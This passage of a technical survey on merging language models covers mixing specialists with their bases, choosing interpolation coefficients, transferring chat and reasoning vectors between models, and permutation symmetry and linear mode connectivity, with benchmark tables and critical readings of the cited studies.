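| OpenThinker3-7B | 63.8–67.8 | 63.8–66.7 | 24.9 | 31.7 |

OpenThinker3 is the clearest case of mixing failing in the literature covered here. OpenThinker3 and its base each answer about two thirds of the questions, but even a mixture that is 80% base answers fewer than a third. Harmon and colleagues found that the mixtures repeated words or phrases, usually without reaching an answer. The straight line between the two models evidently passes through weights that don't work, so they lack linear connectivity, at least at the two points tested.

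The OpenThinker result is better than the paper's general conclusion suggests, because a mixture with 80% base restored most of what had been lost. Accuracy on the liberal arts questions rose from 59.2 to 73.3, slightly above the base's 73.0. On the maths questions the base scored 65.3, OpenThinker 72.1 and the mixture 70.1, which kept about 70% of the gain from reasoning training. However, MMLU's maths questions only partly test what OpenThinker was made for, and 6.6% of the specialist's answers still went from right to wrong.

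The third specialist was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Harmon and colleagues report that even a small share of the base made it worse, but with plain averaging, it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. With a coefficient of 0.2, 9.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 10.0% from wrong to right. With 0.8, the figures were 11.1% and 10.2%. Spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the models instead of a straight line, did more damage. At 0.8, 15.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 7.5% from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues may also have merged different models from the ones they describe. They describe the pair as the general Qwen2.5 and its coder version, but the starting accuracies in their tables match the coder model and its instruction-tuned version. This case is therefore weak evidence about mixing a coder with its general base.

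Harmon and colleagues tried only two coefficients, 0.2 and 0.8, which leaves out the middle range where NatureLM-audio did well. Testing more coefficients probably wouldn't have helped OpenThinker3, which failed near both ends of the range, but it might have improved the results for the other two models.

Thede and colleagues found a different problem when they mixed legally trained models with their instruction-tuned originals. The mixtures worked, but a larger share of the legal model always improved legal performance and lowered average performance on general abilities. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they compared plain averaging with several versions of TIES and DARE, two methods that discard part of the weight change before merging. The trade-off was somewhat steeper with some methods than with others, but none avoided it. Lowering the rank or learning rate of a LoRA adapter led to the same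 trade-off.

Such a trade-off is a weak argument against mixing by itself, because some exchange between legal and general ability is expected and what matters is its size. The idealized calculation above also has a trade-off at every setting, yet the halfway mixture keeps three quarters of each ability. These models had also gained little legal skill that mixing could preserve. Legal instruction tuning had raised scores on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, by 9.6% for Llama 3.1 8B but by only 1.2% for Qwen 14B and 1.5% for Gemma 12B, all relative to the original score. Thede and colleagues also measured legal and general abilities separately, whereas the largest gains for NatureLM-audio came on a request that required both specialized and general abilities.

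Thomson's results appear to contradict those of Thede and colleagues, because merging beat gentler training on both counts. One likely reason is that Thomson's developers trained the model further after merging. Thede and colleagues found limited support for this explanation when they merged first and then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The model regained some legal performance and kept some of the benefit of the merge.

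Other specialized models show the same trade-off. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, which writes computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean, had almost completely lost the ability to call external tools. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports on mixing it with its base, Qwen3-32B. On both benchmarks, a larger share of the base restored more tool calls but lowered the model's success at proving theorems. *CFA* (2026) describes nine mixtures of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model for images and text, with a version trained by reinforcement learning to navigate. It reports that every increase in the base's share weakened navigation, but it proposes a competing method, which is a reason to stress this one's weaknesses.

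More elaborate merging methods can also make results worse. *MERGETUNE* (2026) merged CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with a version tuned on a few examples per class. Merging with TIES lowered the combined score on the tuning classes and new classes by 5.33%, and merging with DARE lowered it by 1.07%.

### Does distance explain the difference?

Harmon and colleagues suggest that their specialists had moved further from the base than the models in most merging research, though they did not measure how far any of their models had moved. The idea is plausible because, near the base, the loss is likely to vary smoothly and the average of two good models is likely to be good. Over a longer distance, there is more room for a region of high loss between the models.

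The specialist's distance from the base before merging might determine whether it is safe to interpolate between them, while the mixture's distance from the base might determine how much the mixture has forgotten. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the other.

The ORBIT experiments, which concern the second distance, offer the most direct support. Verma and colleagues saved checkpoints from a run with regular averaging and found that language scores were lower in checkpoints where more weights had changed sign. But all the checkpoints came from a single run, and other things besides distance change during training, so the correlation can't show that distance caused the lower scores.

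Their comparison of two ways to measure distance makes the explanation look weaker. When they limited the share of changed signs to 0.75%, the model scored 29.0% on language and 2.58% on recommendation. When they limited straight-line distance to 500, the model again scored 2.58% on recommendation but only 15.8% on language. A limit of 50 preserved language almost completely but lowered the recommendation score to 1.26%. They tried no value between 50 and 500, so some limit in that range might work as well as limiting sign changes. Still, two models equally good at the new task had forgotten very different amounts, and a developer would have to know which kind of distance to track.

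Thomson is the hardest case for this explanation. Chen and colleagues measured the strength of training as the learning rate times the number of tokens, which they treat as an index of how far the weights move. If the weights moved in proportion to this measure, training ten times as hard and keeping a tenth of the change would leave a model about as far from the start as gentle training with no merge, and the two models should have forgotten about the same amount. Yet the heavily trained and heavily diluted models did better on both general and specialist tests. The heavier training evidently moved the weights in a better direction, not just farther. Altaf's random changes also suggest that direction matters, because they wrecked a model although they were no larger than the changes from its real post-training.

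Thomson's most aggressive training may have been mild compared with the recommender's. Its highest learning rate was a thousandth of the recommender's peak, although learning rates are not directly comparable between models this different. Distance from the base model could matter little until it passes some threshold, then matter a great deal. That would also fit OpenThinker3, if it moved much further from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than OpenThinker did.

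The remaining cases don't settle the matter. NatureLM-audio trained for two million steps and mixed well, but Marincione and colleagues do not report how far its weights moved. The legal models of Thede and colleagues trained for only one pass over 60,000 examples, so their weights had probably moved little, but mixing still reduced their legal skill. For now, a large distance is a reason for caution, but measuring it can't replace testing a few mixtures. Researchers could test the explanation properly by training several specialists from one base for different lengths of time, measuring how far each moved, and testing the midpoint between each specialist and the base.

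### Choosing the coefficient

Testing mixtures is cheap enough that there is little reason to copy a coefficient from another model. Marincione and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. A developer can proceed as follows:

1. Divide the test questions into one set for choosing the coefficient and another to leave untouched until the end. Both need general questions, specialist questions and some tasks that require both abilities, such as a specialist question with an unusual format.
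2. Decide how much specialist performance the application can afford to lose. It is easy to be generous about this after seeing an attractive general score.
3. Build mixtures with $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and score each one on the first set. The mixture at $\alpha = 1$ should reproduce the specialist's own scores and the one at $\alpha = 0$ the base's, provided the specialist has no extra parts such as an audio encoder. If they don't, there is probably a mistake in the merging code.
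4. Plot the general score against the specialist score, with one point per coefficient. Discard any mixture that another one beats on both scores.
5. Look for mixtures that score well below both parents on the same test, and read some of their answers. Repeated phrases or missing answers, as with OpenThinker3, mean that the line crosses a bad region. If this happens over most of the range, try another method of restoration.
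6. From the mixtures that meet the minimum set in step 2, choose the one with the best general score or the best score on the combined tasks, depending on the application. Try a few values on either side of it, but ignore differences smaller than the noise between repeated runs.
7. Test the chosen mixture, the specialist and the base on the untouched questions, and count the answers that changed from right to wrong as well as comparing the averages. If the mixture now falls below the minimum, don't go back and pick another coefficient using the same questions, because they would no longer be a fair test.

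## Adding instruction following or reasoning from a related model

A developer who pretrains a raw model further on Korean or on financial news gets a specialist that continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Mixing the specialist with its base cannot fix this, because the raw model was never trained to follow instructions. But the raw model's publisher has often released an instruction-tuned version too. Anyone can subtract the raw model's weights from the instruction-tuned model's weights and add the resulting task vector, which researchers call a chat vector, to the specialist.

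### The operation step by step

The method needs three models with the same architecture: the base model, its instruction-tuned version, and a specialist trained from that base model.

1. Subtract the raw model from the instruction-tuned one, weight by weight. This gives the chat vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{raw}}$.
2. Add it to the specialist: $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{specialized}} + \lambda\tau$. Most researchers start with a coefficient of 1.
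3. Skip any matrices that don't match. Developers who adapt a model to a new language often add tokens to its vocabulary, which changes the size of the matrices at the model's input and output. The specialist keeps its own version of these.
4. Test the result against both the specialist and the instruction-tuned donor.

With a coefficient of 1, rearranging the sum gives a second description of the same model:

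$$\theta_{\text{specialized}} + (\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{raw}}) = \theta_{\text{instruct}} + (\theta_{\text{specialized}} - \theta_{\text{raw}})$$

Adding instruction following to a legal specialist therefore produces the same weights as adding the legal training to a general assistant. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) takes the second route in one of its two setups. It trains a LoRA adapter for the raw model on Portuguese oil-well drilling reports, then attaches it to the instruction-tuned version, because further pretraining of an instruction-tuned model can damage its instruction following. The two routes give different results when the coefficient is not 1, since halving the chat vector halves only the instruction tuning, while halving the adapter halves only the specialist training.

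If a specialist was fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned base, its weights already include the instruction tuning, and adding the chat vector adds it a second time. Mixing the specialist's weights with the base's is a more sensible first attempt.

### Chat vectors for Chinese and Korean

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "chat vector" in *Chat Vector*. They continued pretraining the base Llama 2 13B model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and compared several ways of turning the result into an assistant. GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 80 questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

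| Route to a Chinese assistant | Score |
|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, then the chat vector | 7.03 |
| Chinese pretraining, then fine-tuning on about 80,000 examples | 6.13 |
| Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning, then the chat vector | 7.37 |
| The same pretraining and fine-tuning, starting from Llama 2 Chat | 6.46 |

The vector beat fine-tuning without any further training. GPT-4, which marked the answers, had also written most of the fine-tuning examples, which if anything should have biased it in favor of fine-tuning. The last row of the table suggests that a model already tuned to follow instructions loses some of that ability during the Chinese training, so it is better to add the instruction tuning at the end.

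The test was small, with eighty questions and one automatic judge, and the vector alone did not always beat fine-tuning. On a second model, Chinese-LLaMA 13B, ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.58, the vector alone 7.07, and the two together 7.86. On both models, combining the vector with fine-tuning beat using either one alone.

The strength of the vector affects both the quality and the language of the replies. Halving it on Chinese-LLaMA cut the model's score from 7.07 to 4.61. Huang and colleagues tried this because the full vector often made the model answer in English. Only 65% of its replies to the 80 questions were in Chinese, and only 21% of its replies to a set of Chinese safety prompts, so the 7.07 overstates how useful the full vector is to anyone who needs Chinese answers. At half strength, nearly every reply was in Chinese. Llama 2 Chat learned to converse mostly in English, and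 the subtraction cannot separate the ability to converse from the use of English. Fine-tuning on Chinese examples first and then adding half the vector solved the problem, with a score of 7.89 and every reply in Chinese.

The approach also worked on other models. A Korean version of Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with fine-tuning. Breeze, a version of Mistral 7B further pretrained on Traditional Chinese, has a larger vocabulary than Mistral, so Huang and colleagues left out the input and output matrices. They added the rest of Mistral's vector at half strength, and the result scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for the assistant that Breeze's developers had trained.

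The vector enabled the model to refuse some unsafe requests and keep track of a conversation, as well as answer single prompts. In one sample chat, the model with the vector recalled a phrase from an earlier turn that a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 Chat failed to recall, even though the Chinese fine-tuning data contained only single-turn conversations.

Huang and colleagues also argue that the vector causes little forgetting. The evidence for language is good. On the English version of the questions, a 7B model that went through Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning scored 1.64, and one with the vector in place of fine-tuning scored 7.04, not far below Llama 2 Chat's 7.91. The evidence for knowledge is much weaker, because the model had almost nothing to forget on TMMLU+, a multiple-choice test in Traditional Chinese. Its accuracy was 25.9% without the vector and 26.9% with it, and guessing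 among four options gives 25%.

### Moving post-training between versions of Llama

Two groups later used the same subtraction to try to avoid repeating instruction tuning whenever a company releases a new base model. They added the previous version's vector to the new model instead. These base models had no specialty, so the experiments show how well a vector transfers to a new version but not whether a specialized model keeps its skill.

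In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) computed the instruction vector of Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the base Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Llama 3.0 Instruct (donor) | Raw Llama 3.1 | Raw Llama 3.1 + 3.0 vector | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
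| MATH (harder maths) | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

Llama 3.1 with the Llama 3.0 instruction-tuning vector added followed instructions slightly better than Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta trained from the same base model. But it scored only 29.9 on MATH, compared with 50.3 for Llama 3.1 Instruct, because the vector came from a model without the mathematical training Meta gave the later version. Llama 3.0 Instruct itself scored only 28.8. Instruction tuning had lowered Llama 3.0's MMLU score from 66.7 to 64.9, and adding the vector also lowered Llama 3.1's, from 66.8 to 65.1.

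The reverse experiment supports this reading. Adding the Llama 3.1 vector to the raw Llama 3.0 raised its MATH score to 44.7, well above the 28.8 of Llama 3.0's official assistant. The two raw models score similarly on MATH, at 17.3 and 19.3, so most of the gap between the two official assistants must come from their post-training. On GPQA, however, the score rose only to 25.9, below the 31.5 of Llama 3.0's official assistant.

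Lin and colleagues made a finer comparison using the Tülu 3 assistants, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama 3.1 in three stages, releasing a model after each. They subtracted the weights of base Llama 3.1 from those of each release and added the difference to base Llama 3.0.

| Training included in the vector | Tülu 3: GSM8K | Tülu 3: IFEval | Llama 3.0 + vector: GSM8K | Llama 3.0 + vector: IFEval |
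|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 76.2 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| The above and better/worse pairs | 84.1 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| The above and reinforcement learning | 87.9 | 81.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 |

Reinforcement learning improved Tülu's maths but did not change its instruction following, and adding the vector to Llama 3.0 had the same effects. A developer choosing a donor can therefore learn a lot from the donor's own scores.

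The forecast is not exact, and the resulting model can outscore the donor. On IFEval, Llama 3.1 with the older vector scored 83.3 against the donor's 76.6. With only about 540 prompts in the test, its lead over Meta's own assistant (80.5) could be chance, but its lead over the donor is less likely to be. The resulting model's behavior evidently depends partly on the target. Lin and colleagues also found, using checkpoints of OLMo 2, that transfer can fail when the two models are too far apart.

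Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tested the same addition at Meta on models with 8 and 70 billion weights. In their headline result, the raw Llama 3.1 70B with the Llama 3 vector averages 75.9 over twelve tests, about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 assistant's 80.1. But Llama 3 Instruct, which supplied the vector, averages 76.2, so the 95% figure, though correct, makes the method look more useful than it was here. On these tests, a company that added the old vector to the new raw model would have done no better than by keeping its old assistant.

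The combined model with 8 billion weights reaches about 90% of the official Llama 3.1 assistant's average score, and the biggest gap is in tool use. On API Bank, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, the combined model scored 51.9, the official assistant 82.1 and the donor 48.9. As with MATH, the donor's older post-training had taught the skill poorly, so the vector added little of it.

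Cao and colleagues offer a formula for predicting the result before building the model. Writing $S$ for a score on some test,

$$S_{\text{predicted}} = S_{\text{target, raw}} + S_{\text{donor, instruct}} - S_{\text{donor, raw}}$$

For Llama 3.1 with the Llama 3.0 vector, the predicted MATH score is 19.3 + 28.8 − 17.3 = 30.8, close to the 29.9 that Lin and colleagues measured. Cao and colleagues found that predictions made this way accounted for over 99% of the variation across more than 500 results at each model size.

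That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because any formula that roughly separates easy tests from hard ones will correlate strongly when scores run from near 0 to above 90. The formula also depends on raw models' scores, which can be badly misleading. The raw Llama 3 70B scored 4.4% on GSM8K, while the much smaller raw 8B model scored 50.3%. The larger model was almost certainly better at maths but failed to answer in the expected form. On API Bank at 70B, the combined model scored 82.9, much closer to the donor's own 85.2 than to the formula's prediction of 13.3 + 85.2 − 37.9 = 60.6.

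### Moving the specialty to a new model

Cao and colleagues describe four situations in which a developer might add vectors:

- adding a general instruction vector to a newer raw model, as above;
- adding a specialist's vector to a newer raw model, to avoid repeating the specialist training;
- adding a general instruction vector to a raw model that somebody has pretrained further on a new domain;
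- adding a weighted sum of a general vector and a specialist's vector to a newer raw model.

They tested the second and fourth with Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a community model for medicine. Its vector is the full difference between its weights and those of the raw Llama 3, so it includes any general instruction tuning it had as well as the medical training. The medical column below averages scores on six subject tests, including anatomy and clinical knowledge.

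| Model (8 billion weights) | IFEval | MATH | Medical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 66.2 | 27.6 | 77.5 |
| Medical model | 52.3 | 21.7 | 93.0 |
| Raw Llama 3.1 + medical vector | 75.4 | 24.4 | 89.8 |
| Raw Llama 3.1 + half medical vector + half Llama 3.1 instruction vector | 82.3 | 40.8 | 84.1 |

Most of the medical skill carried over to a newer base model. Adding half of each vector produced a much better general assistant, but it kept less than half of the medical model's lead over Llama 3 Instruct, so developers who want both will have to give up some medical skill.

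The 93% average is very high for a model this small, and its training data may have contained questions similar to the test. The 23-point jump in instruction following is also hard to explain. Cao and colleagues credit the newer base, but in their own tests the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on IFEval than the raw Llama 3 8B, at 32.3 against 40.0.

Lin and colleagues did something similar with languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on about 15,000 examples each of Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each vector to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both models were general assistants, and each vector contained only the language training. These are the scores on a translated version of MMLU.

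| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned on the language | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + language vector | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

Turkish gained 15.5 points and Malagasy 4.7, but Sinhala gained nothing. Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored 33.0 in Sinhala, above the fine-tuned donor's 29.0, so the donor had little to add. The Sinhala vector had raised Llama 3.0's score by 5.7 points. The formula above would predict the same gain for Llama 3.1, but the gain evidently depends on the model that receives the vector.

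Several of the starting scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. For Malagasy, which few people write online, this could plausibly be because the models know little of the language. That explanation is less likely for Turkish, so the Turkish training may partly have taught the models to answer in the form the test expects.

### Reasoning vectors

A chat vector contains everything that happened between the raw model and the assistant. Researchers can try for something narrower by subtracting two models that differ only in the last stage of training. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, did this with two sizes of Qwen2.5. For each size they took one model fine-tuned on the worked solutions in GSM8K's training set and another that had also learned from the same problems by GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at each problem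 and training favors the better ones. Then

$$v_{\text{reason}} = \theta_{\text{GRPO}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}$$

where SFT (supervised fine-tuning) marks the model trained on worked solutions. Both models have seen the same problems, so the subtraction should cancel much of what they learned about the problems themselves and leave what reinforcement learning added. Zbeeb and colleagues added the vector at full strength to Qwen2.5-Instruct, a general assistant and not a specialist. They tested it with and without the words "Think step by step" in front of each question.

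| Test | 1.5B | 1.5B + vector | 1.5B + vector + prompt | 7B | 7B + vector | 7B + vector + prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard (logic and similar) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The paper emphasizes the gains with the prompt, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K for the smaller model. But the results table has no score for the original assistant with the same prompt, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from the prompt alone. The gain without the prompt is a fairer measure of the vector's effect, and on GSM8K it was 2.6 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. Each result comes from a single run. The unmodified 1.5B model scored 45.1 in one experiment and 45.7 in another, so at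 least some of a two-point change could be noise. Still, the vector alone improved scores in nine of the ten comparisons. It also helped when the researchers made the maths problems harder, shuffled the sentences in them, or added typos and irrelevant numbers.

The largest gain, on BigBenchHard, is the hardest to interpret. Three of its five tasks are multiple-choice, and guessing on those would earn about 11% overall, so a model that scores 6.7% is probably failing to give answers the scorer can read. Learning to state an answer clearly would raise its score without any better reasoning. The GSM8K scores are suspect too, because the raw Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model, scored higher in Altaf's tests than the 7B assistant did here. The test setup probably did not bring out what the Qwen2.5 assistants could do, so a vector could help by changing how they answer.

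Zbeeb and colleagues also subtracted the vector from the 1.5B assistant. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 33.4%, and they take this as evidence that the vector represents reasoning. A large drop alone does not show this, because Altaf's random weight changes also severely damaged a model's maths performance. The right comparison would have been a random change of the same size.

Donor models trained on school maths learned a narrow skill, so the gains from transferring it were small. A task vector from GSM8K training raised HumanEval scores by about two points, and one from code training raised GSM8K scores by 2.1 points. Both results hint that some general ability transfers, but the gains are far too small to turn an ordinary assistant into a strong reasoning model.

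### Specialists as targets

Most of the target models so far were newer raw models or general assistants. The exceptions are the Chinese and Korean models, which were specialized in a language. There is less evidence for models specialized in a subject.

Cao and colleagues' third situation covers only a tiny specialty, though it otherwise seems like the right test. They invented a document about a fictional neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy, trained the base Llama 3.1 models on it for 125 short steps at 8B and 60 at 70B, and then added the instruction vector. Both resulting models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the document, while the official assistants answered none.

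The side effects are more informative because the vector was apparently Llama 3.1's own. Without the extra pretraining, the sum would be exactly Llama 3.1 Instruct, so any difference from it must come from those few steps or from noise in the tests. At 8B, general knowledge and school maths hardly changed, but HumanEval fell from 69.5 to 60.4 and BFCL, another test of tool use, fell from 67.9 to 56.5. The 70B model lost less. If training on a single document can lower scores that much, training on billions of tokens could lower them further, although Cao and colleagues also suggest that their short training lacked a final phase at a falling learning rate.

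In *The Construction of Instruction-tuned LLMs for Finance without Instruction Data*, Hirano (2024) further pretrained a general model on financial text and added the general model's instruction vector. Hirano reports that this produced a working Japanese financial assistant with no financial instruction data.

A vector can even help a model that has been retrained to generate text differently. Ordinary language models write from left to right, while diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, in flexible order. Developers often make diffusion models by retraining an ordinary model. In *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) added the instruction vector of Qwen2.5-7B to Dream-7B, a diffusion model made from the raw Qwen2.5-7B. Its IFEval score rose from 49.7 to 59.2,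 and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 20.8 to 40.2. Dream's own instruction tuning had reached 63.0 and 38.4. Averaging these two models gave higher scores than either, at 72.8 and 45.0.

These transfers had clear limits. On DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for code, the matching coder vector raised the score on one of three tests by about a point and lowered the other two. Long reasoning also transferred less well than instruction following. Qwen3-8B's vector raised a diffusion model from 5.8% to 21.2% on AIME24, a mathematics competition, but the model's own reasoning training had taken it to 71.7%. Vectors from diffusion models made ordinary models worse. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because an ordinary model has none of the changes that a diffusion vector builds on, whereas a diffusion model inherits the weights that an ordinary vector was made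 for.

Vectors from further pretraining, such as the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were 70 to 82 times as large as the post-training vectors, and neither of the two tested transferred effectively.

That finding may help explain the worst result for a subject specialist. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to add reasoning to Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, a medical model. The donor was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had trained on long written-out solutions. Adding the two models' task vectors together lowered the medical model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 54.5 to 33.3. Its GSM8K score fell from 69.4 to 62.2, although the donor scored 87.2. *RCP-Merging* (2025) also reports that merging a reasoning model with a domain model often makes the output collapse.

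The GSM8K figure may be wrong. Yang and colleagues also report nearly identical GSM8K and MATH scores for six merging methods on a very different target, a safety-tuned Qwen model, so one set is probably a copying error. This problem doesn't affect the drop on MedQA, and the score on a second medical test, PubMedQA, fell from 51.0 to 22.8.

A likely cause is that DeepSeek trained the donor from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not from the general Qwen2.5-7B. If Yang and colleagues subtracted the general model, as their formulas suggest, their "reasoning vector" also contained all of Qwen2.5-Math's further pretraining, which is the kind of change that Qin and colleagues could not transfer. The result would then be evidence against subtracting the wrong parent model more than against adding reasoning to a medical model. Nobody has run the experiment with a medical model and a reasoning model that share an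 immediate parent.

Yang and colleagues instead blame interference between the two vectors, so they add only part of each. Using sample data for each ability, they measure how strongly a small change in each weight would change the loss. They keep the 5% of the reasoning vector where this sensitivity is lowest and the 5% of the medical vector where it is highest. They then drop any weight selected from both vectors and add the rest to the base model. The resulting model scored 73.8 on GSM8K and solved 11 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 2 for the medical model, but its MedQA score of 48.0 was still 6.5 points below the medical model's.

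## Which models a task vector can be moved between

Yang and colleagues tried to combine a medical model and a reasoning model that had the same architecture but different immediate parents. Adding their vectors together lowered the medical model's score on its exam questions by 21 points. Whether a vector can be moved therefore depends on how the target is related to the model that the vector starts from, not just on whether their weights have the same shape. For a chat vector, that starting model is the donor's raw base.

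A task vector can be added directly to a model only if that model has the same architecture as the one the vector came from, including the number of layers, their widths and the number of attention heads. The tokenizer and vocabulary should match too. Each row of a model's input embedding matrix belongs to one token, so if row 5,000 stands for "court" in one model and "ing" in the other, adding the vector changes the wrong token's embedding.

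The two models also need to derive from the same pretrained model, and their configuration files don't show whether they do. If they don't, weights at the same position in each model can have unrelated functions.

### The same function with different weights

Suppose network A has one input, $x$, and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies $x$ by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. The network multiplies each neuron's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products. Network B is network A with its neurons in the opposite order.

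| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for $x=1$ | Output for $x=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Midpoint of A and B | (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0 |
| A after fine-tuning | (1, −1) | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| B + A's task vector | (−1, 1) | (4, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| B + reordered task vector | (−1, 1) | (2, 3) | 3 | 2 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, but their neurons are in different orders, and averaging their weights produces a network that always outputs 0. Fine-tuning A to triple its output for positive inputs adds 2 to its first outgoing weight, and this change is the task vector. In B, the first neuron handles negative inputs, so adding A's task vector doubles B's output for negative inputs and leaves its output for positive inputs unchanged. Reordering the vector to match B's neurons fixes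 the problem.

The same thing happens in large networks. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons of layer $\ell$, the network computes the same function after the change

$$W'_\ell = PW_\ell,\qquad b'_\ell = Pb_\ell,\qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

where $b_\ell$ holds constants that the layer adds to its outputs. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{3498}$ such orderings for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons. Chance decides which one a training run ends up with, so two networks trained from separate random starts will almost never agree. The same obstacle affects LoRA adapters moved between unrelated models, and a publisher can create it deliberately by shuffling a model's neurons to prevent merging.

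### Linear connectivity

Researchers test whether two models' weights are compatible by mixing them in different proportions and looking for a rise in error. With $E$ as the error rate, the height of the barrier between two models is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1} E\big(\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(\theta_1)+E(\theta_2)\big)$$

Two models are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested 30 mixtures of each pair of image classifiers and treated a barrier under two percentage points as zero.

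Frankle and colleagues gave two copies of a network the same random starting weights and trained them on the same images in different orders. For all but the smallest network, error rose to the level of random guessing when the weights were set partway between those of the two trained copies. This rise disappeared when the copies shared the first 1.5% to 3% of training on a set of small photos, or the first 16% to 20% on the much larger ImageNet collection. For two of the networks, it also disappeared when each copy got a full-length training run after the split, so the shorter separate training doesn't explain the result.

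Two language models fine-tuned from one base share all of its pretraining, so they are much more likely to be connected than these copies. But fine-tuning can break the connection, as it did between OpenThinker3 and its base. Connectivity also concerns the line between two models, and adding a task vector usually moves the target off that line. A low barrier is a good sign that the two models' weights play matching roles, but the vector still needs testing.

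### Five checkpoints of one model

Lin and colleagues studied what happens when the two models share an ancestor but their weights have since diverged. They took five checkpoints (weights saved during training) of OLMo 2 7B. Three are from general pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. The other two are from a second stage with more science and maths, after 6,000 and 12,000 steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples, computed the five task vectors and added each one to the other checkpoints. These are the GSM8K scores.

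| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| + vector from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| + vector from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| + vector from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| + vector from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| + vector from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
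| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Moving the vector between checkpoints 4 and 5 works about as well as fine-tuning. Checkpoint 4 gains 8.4 points from checkpoint 5's vector. Checkpoint 1 gains nothing from the same vector, even though fine-tuning it directly on the maths examples raises its score to 45.1.

One explanation is that a vector mostly brings out ability the target already has, and checkpoint 1 had little. Another is that the two checkpoints are too far apart. Lin and colleagues favor both, concluding that stronger models make better use of a vector and that transfer works best between linearly connected models. But they inferred which models were connected from which transfers worked, and did not measure any barriers, so their results don't show that the connections made those transfers work. The checkpoints furthest from checkpoint 5 are also the worst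 at maths, which makes the effects of distance and ability hard to separate.

The table shows that distance between checkpoints can't by itself explain which transfers work. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are the same distance apart whichever way a vector is moved, yet checkpoint 3's vector raises checkpoint 4's score by 4.1 points and checkpoint 4's vector lowers checkpoint 3's by 1.8. Checkpoint 4 was already good at these problems, so its fine-tuning may have built on skills that checkpoint 3 lacked, and its vector wouldn't contain those skills. A capable target isn't enough either, because checkpoint 4 solves 64.5% of the problems alone and only 27.5% with checkpoint 1's vector.

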